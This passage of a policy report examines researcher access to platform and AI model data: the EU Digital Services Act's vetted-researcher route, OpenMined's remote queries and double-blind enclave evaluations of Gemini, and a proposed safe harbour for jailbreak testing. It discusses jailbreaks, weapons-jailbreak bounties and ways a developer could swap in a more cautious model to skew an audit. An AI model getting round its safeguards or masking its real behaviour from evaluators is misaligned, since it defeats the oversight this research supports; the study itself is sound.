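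The researchers replied that they stood by their findings and that their paper had warned that results might differ with another algorithm or at another time. That is a fair defence of the paper, since a comparison between two feeds can be correct even if one of them was temporary. But it does not answer the critics' main point. Most readers wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does, and the experiment could not show that. The changes may also have narrowed the gap between the two feeds, which would make an effect on attitudes harder to detect.

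Other academics can now apply to study de-identified data from the project through a University of Michigan archive (*Data from Facebook, Instagram study on 2020 presidential election released*, 2023). They can check the calculations and try new analyses, but they cannot rerun the experiment with the normal algorithm unless Meta agrees.

### Article 40: asking through a regulator

Both of Facebook's projects depended on the company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, makes some of this cooperation mandatory. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, or about a tenth of the population. Companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of these services. These include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental well-being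 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data for studying those risks. Article 40(12) lets them apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts and their like counts. Article 40(4) lets them request data that is not public, but only through a national regulator.

To use the second route, a person must become a "vetted researcher". Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

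1. belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that they need the data and the period requested, and are not asking for too much;
6. study systemic risks in the EU or what companies do to reduce them;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

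Researchers outside the EU can apply too. A researcher may apply to the regulator in their own country, which writes an initial assessment, or directly to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision either way. This is usually Ireland's regulator, because so many technology companies are based in Dublin. In 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

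If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. The Act allows this only if the company lacks access to the data, or if sharing it would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The company must also suggest another way to meet the researcher's need. The regulator decides whether to accept the company's request. The company can seek mediation or go to court, and the regulator can withdraw access later if the researcher stops meeting the conditions, as Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains.

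Companies therefore cannot refuse access on the grounds that a study might make them look bad. They can still object on the grounds of trade secrets, which could cover much of what researchers want to know about a recommendation algorithm.

The second route opened only after the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted a "delegated act", a set of binding detailed rules. It did so on 2 July 2025, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025). The rules created an online portal for applications and required companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Companies must also document the data they share, including its structure and any changes to it, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, Croatia's communications regulator. A request can require researchers to work in a secure environment,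 similar to the trusted research environments used for patient records.

The catalogues and documentation address two of the problems in Facebook's voluntary projects. With a good catalogue, academics would know what to ask for, and a record of changes might have exposed the missing American users sooner. So far, though, the catalogues are superficial, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the talk.

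### How the first requests fared

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of an application they and a colleague submitted on the day the portal opened in October 2025. They wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden paid promotion on TikTok seemed to have helped some candidates unfairly. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably return, as well as private data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

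The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, after around 80 working days. It found that the team had not met five of the seven conditions. The three researchers worked at two Dutch universities but had not proved their status, because their documents were in the wrong language. They had also said too little about commercial independence, data security, why they needed each kind of data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

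Two members of this experienced team had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure. The team writes that it had treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure under Irish law that needed lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from their universities. Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator, and they accept that data about Europe's weaknesses deserves strict protection. But a procedure that needs this much support favours large universities, and small research groups may not bother to apply.

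The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, and some dealt with AI features. A Commission official said that week that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Four months later, Weller said that regulators had still approved none and were going back to applicants with questions several times before considering approval.

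Almost a year after the portal opened, the legal right had produced less data than Facebook's voluntary projects had. Part of the delay is normal for a new law, and no company has yet had the chance to obstruct an approved request.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The route to public data is older, and companies handle those requests themselves, with very different results. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to figures Bruns reported from another conference talk. Goanta and Iamnitchi complained that TikTok's data is incomplete, and if so, approval may not mean much.

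In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The three grounds were restricted access for researchers, misleading account verification and a poor archive of advertisements. X had delayed reviews, set tight limits on the amount of data and prohibited researchers from scraping (collecting pages automatically), according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

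The Commission used the case to settle several disputes about access to public data. Platforms may not charge prices that keep researchers out or reject applicants just because they have no university post or live outside the EU. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that only access to private data requires affiliation with a research organisation, so journalists and independent researchers can qualify to study public posts.

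X had to produce a plan to fix the problems, and the Commission approved it in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The company is also trying to overturn the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). European regulators therefore face diplomatic pressure as well as legal arguments when they enforce researchers' rights against American companies.

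The Commission has moved more slowly against Meta and TikTok. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both had made public data too hard to obtain, with burdensome procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In November 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, but these do not mention researchers.

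All of these cases concern public data. The Commission can punish a company for refusing a request for private data only if a regulator has approved the request.

| | Social Science One | 2020 election study | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company open? | Noisy counts of how people used shared links | Experiments on consenting users, and results that Meta staff calculated from raw data | Private data named in the request |
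| Who set the questions? | Academics, within the limits of the dataset | Academics and Meta together | Researchers, if they study systemic risks |
| Who could refuse? | Facebook | Meta, and users who declined to take part | The regulator; the company can object on two grounds |
| Who controlled publication? | Researchers | The academic leaders, after Meta's privacy and legal checks | Researchers, who must publish free of charge |
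| What followed a breach by the company? | Public criticism and the loss of foundation money | Public criticism, including from the observer | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Does the right reach ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had told the Commission that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (Southern 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The company has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

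Weller explained that the Act has no category for very large AI services, so the Commission designated ChatGPT under the closest one, search engines. That could complicate access to the conversations researchers most want to study. Someone who spends weeks telling ChatGPT about a cosmic secret, for example, may never use it to search the web, and OpenAI could argue that such conversations fall outside the designated search engine. The argument looks weak to the extent that the designation names ChatGPT as a whole, and the Act requires companies to consider harm to users' mental well-being. But no regulator or court has yet had to decide the question.

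If the conversations do count, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for data on how often its chatbot reinforces delusions, and OpenAI could not refuse on the grounds that the answer might help people who are suing it. The request would probably go to the Irish regulator, since OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. The easier route, which covers only public data, would help very little because nearly all chatbot conversations are private. Researchers would have to rely on the route for vetted researchers, through which nobody had received any data by September 2026.

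Researchers might also disagree with OpenAI about what data they were entitled to. Annabell (*Regulating a floating signifier*, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and that platform companies prefer to read it as ready-made, anonymous totals. A total might be enough to count users with signs of psychosis, but a researcher would need the conversations to learn what the chatbot told them.

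Other AI products are covered only if they are large enough or belong to a designated service. For instance, researchers could request data about AI answers in Google Search, which is a designated service, but not about Anthropic's Claude, which isn't. The right is also limited to academics and other non-commercial researchers, so a firm such as Apollo Research would probably not qualify. It applies only to services that people in the EU already use, which excludes unreleased models. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for examining models.

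## OpenMined's pilots: sending questions to a company's data and models

A company that wants to answer a researcher's question, or has to by law, needs a way to do so without exposing its users or its trade secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, has spent years developing free software for this, called PySyft. It carries out remote queries, which run an outsider's analysis on the company's own systems. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenMined tried this on social media recommendations, a language model's training data and one of Google's Gemini models. In the Gemini tests, the outsiders could also hide their test questions from Google.

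### How PySyft carries out a query

An outsider who wants to audit an algorithm usually has three options, according to OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. They can get a copy of it, visit the company's offices, or use an interface that the company has built. A copy may differ from the version in use, and few people can spend weeks on site. A company that designs the interface also decides which questions it can answer. PySyft instead runs on a server inside the company's own cloud and accepts ordinary Python code. A query has six steps:

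1. The owner loads the real asset, such as a log of recommendations, and publishes a mock version with the same structure but invented contents.
2. The outsider studies the mock, writes code for the analysis and tests it there.
3. The outsider submits the code and explains the question.
4. The owner reads the code and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.
5. The approved code runs on the real asset, inside the owner's systems.
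6. The outsider receives the answer, often with random noise added for differential privacy.

The steps resemble OpenSAFELY's, but the company, rather than a public body, decides which requests to approve. It has a good reason to read the code, because a line meant to calculate an average could instead copy out every row. But by reading the code, the company also learns what the outsider suspects.

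### Recommendations at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. New Zealand and France responded to the attack with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies. In September 2022 the coalition announced a project to let outsiders study recommendation algorithms. New Zealand and Microsoft paid for it. The public broadcaster RNZ (2022) reported a budget of about US$1.5 million over nine months.

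Twitter backed the project at its launch, but OpenMined lists only LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video site, as platforms where it installed the software. Four outside researchers had sent queries by the time the first phase ended on 11 November 2023. The first of them gathered basic statistics so that the others could plan their studies. Each company set its own privacy budget.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one of the Dailymotion studies. The data linked each video's title and tags to a measure of how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm had recommended it. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos, and Dailymotion let their code run. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

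LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data to researchers, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the differential privacy software. Each row held the post that ranked first in a user's feed during one session. Researchers could therefore study which posts reached the top, but not what the algorithm had placed below them.

Suggestive videos are a very different subject from terrorism, and researchers cannot tell from a log of recommendations whether the recommendations changed anyone's behaviour. *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025) concludes that companies' internal methods are the best for studying such effects, and proposes applying them to questions of public interest, such as the spread of extremist content. The 2020 election study used experiments of this kind, which required much more help from Meta than running someone else's code would.

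OpenMined concluded that privacy, security and intellectual property were no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. That was premature, since OpenMined warned in the same document that PySyft was not yet ready for use on private data without its help. In 2025 the project's participants still hoped to expand it into a global research network, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A technical solution for algo transparency* (2025). The users OpenMined reported that year were mostly national statistics agencies, according to Digital Public Goods Alliance's *PySyft* (2025). This may be because statistics agencies that pool their figures all want the answer, while a company under audit may not.

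### A search through training data

In October 2024 OpenMined and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a test on a language model's training data. Outsiders almost never see such data, although it can show whether a model has had the chance to learn something dangerous. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages. Some came from a private collection supplied by Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. The evaluator wanted to know whether the documents covered three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

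The query scored each document with a standard search formula called TF-IDF:

score = f · log(N / n)

Here f is how often the search term appears in the document, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. A word that appears in every document scores zero, because log 1 is 0. In a collection of 200,000 documents, a word that appears in only 20 of them scores about 9.2 each time it occurs.

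| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. The team could calculate these percentages only because it already knew which documents were relevant, which an evaluator in a real audit would not know. A search that finds 57% of relevant documents would miss a single dangerous one about 43% of the time. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works on their own data before they send the search.

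EleutherAI inspected the flagged documents and released only a summary. The evaluator had no proof that EleutherAI had searched the data it promised to search, which OpenMined named as a problem for future work. The lack of proof mattered little between two friendly non-profits, but it would matter a great deal if the evaluator were working with a company that expected a bad result.

### Hiding the test questions from the developer

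A remote query protects the owner's secrets but not the evaluator's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect the evaluator's privacy, which makes results harder to trust. If a developer sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, even by accident, and the next model will score too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions are also themselves dangerous, such as those a government might write about biological weapons.

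A secure enclave can protect both the evaluator and the developer. It is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The evaluator sends in the questions, the developer sends in the model, and neither can see what the other sent.

Both first need to know what the enclave will do with their secrets. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of which code the enclave is running, tells them. As the software loads, the machine calculates a fingerprint of each layer, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip then signs a message that contains

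(h₁, …, hₙ, r, k)

- h₁ to hₙ are the fingerprints of the n layers of software.
- r is a random number that the person checking has just chosen, which proves that the message is not an old one.
- k is a public key that only this enclave can unlock.

Each chip makes these signatures using a secret that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. The evaluator compares the fingerprints with those of the code that both sides agreed on. If they match, the evaluator uses k to set up an encrypted connection and sends the questions. Ideally the code is public and anyone can rebuild it, so that a single honest outsider could reveal that the code had been swapped.

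Agreeing on the code is harder when the code is secret, as it usually is for a commercial model. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two columns of numbers, but not one that sends data over the internet.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this for AI evaluation in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AISI. Neither used anything secret. GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five questions from a public biology dataset stood in for the government's. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computers, and the rest preparing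 and approving the code.

Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets on 27 August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model Google had released the year before. The auditing group AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI's staff graded the replies in their test.

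*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the announcement by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), compares the arrangement to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. The tests showed that a company and an evaluator could both keep their secrets, but the technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores, so the public did not learn how safe the model was.

### What both sides still have to trust

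An enclave is secure only if the chip maker and the company running the machine don't work together to break it. The evaluator has to trust the chip maker in any case, because some of the lowest-level software is secret and the signatures can be trusted only if the chip maker keeps its keys safe.

In the Gemini tests, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. Google's services signed and checked the attestation report, and nobody outside the company could rebuild the operating system from its public source. The model also relied on some of Google's private code, which the engineers judged too difficult to replace, so AVERI could neither inspect all of the code nor check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose all this and say AVERI accepted the arrangement.

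AVERI therefore had to trust Google, the company it was hiding its questions from, although less than usual. Through an ordinary API, Google would have received every prompt in readable form, and AVERI would have had only Google's promise not to store them. A stronger test would use another company's cloud and have someone independent of Google check the attestation.

Both sides also face a risk from side channels, which are ways to learn secrets from a computer's behaviour without reading its memory. For example, the time a task takes can reveal something about the data. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves this way. The Gemini tests needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between processors could leak details of how a model works.

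### One query from request to answer

Suppose an evaluator has written 500 conversations in which a user gradually becomes delusional, and wants to know how often a developer's current chatbot agrees with the user. The developer accepts the use of an enclave and never sees the conversations, but it can still affect the result at every step.

1. **The request.** The developer can refuse to take part. It can also offer an older or smaller model, whose results may not apply to the current one.
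2. **The mock.** The developer publishes a mock model that shows what the real one will accept and return. If it accepts only short conversations, the evaluator cannot test whether long ones make the problem worse. If it returns only text, the evaluator cannot see how close the model came to a worse reply.
3. **The code.** The evaluator writes code to send the conversations and grade the replies. The mock's replies are invented, so the evaluator has to check the grading on other models. The developer has no opportunity to interfere here, apart from making the mock a poor guide to the real thing.
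4. **The review.** The developer can reject the code, ask for changes or take so long that the chatbot has changed in the meantime. It can also insist on a single total instead of separate figures for each kind of delusion.
5. **The model.** The developer loads the weights, and could load a more cautious version than the one its customers use. It could also leave out the hidden instructions that shape the product's replies.
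6. **The run.** Whoever set up the enclave can switch it off. If that is the developer, it can stop the test before there is an answer.
7. **The answer.** The two sides agree in advance who receives the result. The developer can make its approval depend on seeing the result first or on keeping it private.

If the customers' version agrees with the user in 60 of the 500 conversations, the correct answer is 12%. A more cautious version might agree in 20, and the evaluator would report 4%. The attestation would still be valid, because the agreed code ran and counted 20.

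A fingerprint of the weights would help only if the evaluator could confirm that the live product used weights with the same fingerprint. Beers and Toner hope that future versions of the software will detect when a company has deleted logs before an audit or swapped the model. Until then, the evaluator could send harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public chatbot and compare the replies. This might expose a crude swap but could miss a careful one, and it cannot work for an unreleased model.

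### Who should approve the questions?

| | Christchurch Call project | EleutherAI demonstration | Gemini tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the owner open? | Logs of recommendations | Training data, for searches only | A released model, for prompts only |
| Who set the questions? | Researchers, with the company's approval | OpenMined and EleutherAI together | The evaluators, who kept their prompts secret |
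| Who could refuse? | Dailymotion or LinkedIn | EleutherAI | Google or the evaluator |
| Who controlled publication? | The Christchurch Call published a report | The partners, after EleutherAI checked the results | The partners, who published no scores |

The published accounts don't mention any penalty for breaking the terms. An owner could stop answering questions and a researcher could complain publicly, but neither had much else to threaten the other with.

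Beers and Toner, who are otherwise enthusiastic about the technology, acknowledge that the owner could approve or deny any question in every pilot they studied. PySyft's protections don't limit this power, and they may make its use harder to notice. A company that answers ten convenient questions with excellent privacy safeguards looks open, even if it refused an eleventh that nobody outside knows about.

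Companies have a reasonable case for a veto over unsafe code. They know their own data best, are most likely to notice code that would leak it, and are legally responsible if it leaks. Without a veto, few would have volunteered for a pilot. But these reasons don't justify rejecting questions a company dislikes. PySyft's review uses the same veto for both, so a company can reject an unwelcome question and call the code a security risk.

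Enclaves weaken the veto somewhat. Google could not reject individual prompts in the Gemini tests because it could not read them, but it knew which benchmark AVERI was using and could have declined. Hidden questions also make a bad result harder to act on, since the developer cannot check whether the test was fair or see what went wrong. The evaluator could reveal a few examples afterwards, but could not then use them again.

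One remedy is to let a neutral body approve the questions. The company could then object only that the code was unsafe, and the neutral body would rule on any such objection. In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. OpenMined's head, Trask, cited this bill and another that would let independent auditors inspect platforms in a statement to the Senate.

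A neutral body would need staff who understand both the code and the company's systems, or it would have to accept the company's claims about security. Those staff would see trade secrets and could leak them. They would also add delay. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review already slow these tests more than computing does. The European regulators who play this role for social media data had approved no requests after almost a year. Few companies would give up their veto unless a law required it.

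Publishing every refusal would be easier. In the 2024 enclave trial, OpenMined gave both partners a log of every action, and a public version could list each request, who made it, what the company decided and why. OpenSAFELY already publishes a log of the analyses it runs. Readers could then see whether a company repeatedly refused requests on one subject, even if nobody could overrule the refusals.

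A log also has drawbacks. It could reveal a researcher's idea to rivals or an upcoming test to the developer, so some entries would have to stay secret for a while. Researchers could submit requests that had no chance of approval, just to make a company look secretive. A company could also privately discourage researchers before they made a formal request, and the log wouldn't show it. Still, a developer could start a log immediately, without a new regulator.

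Governments could make such a log a condition of working with a developer, and at least one is interested in the technology. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to study private evaluation methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work will inform voluntary standards.

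## Testing without permission: the proposed safe harbour for AI researchers

In OpenMined's pilots, outsiders could run a test only after the owner of the data or model approved it. But anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude account can test the released product without asking, though the company may close the account or even sue. In 2024 a group of AI researchers asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules.

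### What a tester risks

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which generally forbid attempts to produce violent, sexual or dangerous material, but many safety tests consist of such attempts. To learn whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, a tester has to ask it, often with a jailbreak (a technique for getting around the model's safeguards). To the company, a researcher doing this looks the same as a criminal, as Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) point out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation.

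The most likely penalty for testing without permission is a ban. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who proposed the safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. One was Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without explanation. A banned researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses. The paper withholds details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers, so readers cannot tell how many followed criticism of the company. It also acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

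A lawsuit is less likely, but two US laws make it possible. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law, which forbids using a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but testing a model for biased or delusional replies may not count. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, courts have limited the losses a company can sue over to technical harm, such as corrupted files. A conversation with a chatbot rarely causes such harm.

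The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets companies sue people who break a digital lock on copyrighted material. A developer could argue that a model's safeguards are such a lock. OpenAI has described testing as hacking. In February 2024 it tried to have the New York Times' copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

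Longpre and colleagues report that this uncertainty leads researchers to choose milder tests, delay their work or share findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already do such research, so it is a weak basis for estimating how common the problem is and leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

The best-known precedent comes from social media, where Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and why Facebook had shown them, so the researchers did not need Facebook to give them data. Shortly before the 2020 election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop using the extension, according to Flux (2021).

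On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and the project's apps, pages and access to Facebook's programming interfaces (Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, 2021). Edelson said this happened hours after the team told the company it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The ban also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who used the project's data.

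Facebook said it was protecting privacy. According to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*, it accused the team of evading its detection systems and collecting usernames and profile links, including those of people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later, Levine (2021), head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, replied in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. By then, Facebook had admitted that the settlement did not require the ban.

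The privacy argument was weak too. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had audited the extension and said that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water", according to The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021). Three senators asked in a U.S. Senate letter (2021) whether the "users" who had not consented were advertisers. They also questioned Facebook's official substitute data, which reportedly covered only the three months before the election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen.

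Facebook had reason to be wary after Cambridge Analytica, but it was judging research about itself. A promise not to sue would not have helped the NYU team, because Facebook could end their project without going to court.

### The two halves of the proposal

Longpre and colleagues therefore asked for protection from both lawsuits and bans. For the legal protection, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under the anti-hacking or copyright laws. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and if someone else sued a researcher, it would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

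The technical half of the safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers and would not restrict a study because it might hurt the company's interests. Researchers who lost an account could appeal through a transparent process, preferably with independent reviewers, and would get the account back if they had followed the rules.

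In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users;
- stop if they came across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

The protection would cover testing for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. At the time, Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. The proposal rejects that condition because a company could use it to withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. If a dispute reached court, a judge would look at what the researcher had done.

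The paper proposes two ways to take decisions about account access away from the company. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's account, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could start without approval and appeal if the company suspended them. Approval in advance is safer for the company but favours people affiliated with an institution, so an artist like Southen would probably depend on the appeal.

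More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

### Would bad actors claim protection?

Developers may object that someone who wanted instructions for a chemical weapon could claim to be a researcher, and that a company that hesitated to ban that person might help an attack.

Under the proposal, protection would depend on conduct. A criminal who sells a jailbreak or uses it to attack someone would break the rules and lose protection. The company would promise only not to sue, so criminal law would still apply. I don't think the legal half of the proposal leaves a gap that matters much, because few people planning a chemical attack worry about a lawsuit over terms of service.

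The reply is weaker for the technical half of the proposal. A company has to decide whether to block an account during a conversation, before it can know what the user will do with the answer, and it cannot take back a dangerous answer. The disclosure rule offers limited protection because a malicious user could report one jailbreak and keep another. Advance approval therefore makes sense for the most dangerous subjects. Wrongly leaving an account open does much less damage in tests of bias, copyright or delusion, so a quick appeal should be enough for those.

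Some tests would remain legally risky whatever a company promised. Generating sexual images of children can be a crime even for a researcher, and only governments can make exceptions to criminal law.

### How companies and the Copyright Office responded

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

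Researchers also asked the government for protection. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass the controls on generative AI systems to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Longpre and representatives of copyright owners spoke at the Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) in April.

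The office refused the exemption in October 2024. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The NTIA, which advises on these exemptions, had taken a different view, warning in its letter that software vendors use access controls to resist research that could reveal flaws (NTIA, 2024).

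Perlmutter's reasoning fits the NYU case, in which Facebook could block the researchers just by banning their accounts. An exemption would not have restored a banned account. But the refusal left researchers without a clear statement that their work was lawful, and such a statement might have reassured cautious university lawyers.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published *Safe Harbor*, a standard safe harbour for AI research. Under its terms, a company cannot decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection afterwards. These terms address two of the main complaints from 2024. However, adoption is voluntary, each company still chooses which systems researchers may test, and the promise covers legal action but not account bans.

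### Developers' own programmes

Researchers can avoid some of these risks by joining a developer's own programme. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered researchers free or discounted API access. Applicants described their project and waited about a month or more for an answer. The companies chose whom to admit and could favour work that suited their priorities or posed little commercial threat. Anthropic also donated API credits to a US government scheme for researchers, but not for research on model safety.

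Companies still select the outside researchers who test their models. OpenAI, for example, vets the members of its testing network, commissions their work and decides who gets which task, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outsiders who find jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the terms in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings by criteria they cannot see. Secrecy protects the public until the problem is fixed, but Anthropic forbids researchers to reveal a jailbreak without its consent even afterwards, when secrecy mostly protects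 the company's reputation.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has a stake in better reporting channels. But the companies' exclusions are public, and sending only an automated reply to a report of this kind is hard to excuse.

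| | NYU Ad Observatory | OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Proposed safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company open? | Nothing; volunteers shared the ads they saw | Models for accepted applicants to attack | Released models, through ordinary accounts |
| Who set the questions? | The researchers | The company | The researchers |
| Who could refuse? | Volunteers, and Facebook by closing accounts | The company | Independent reviewers, where a study needs approval |
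| Who controlled publication? | The researchers | The company | The researchers, after an agreed delay |
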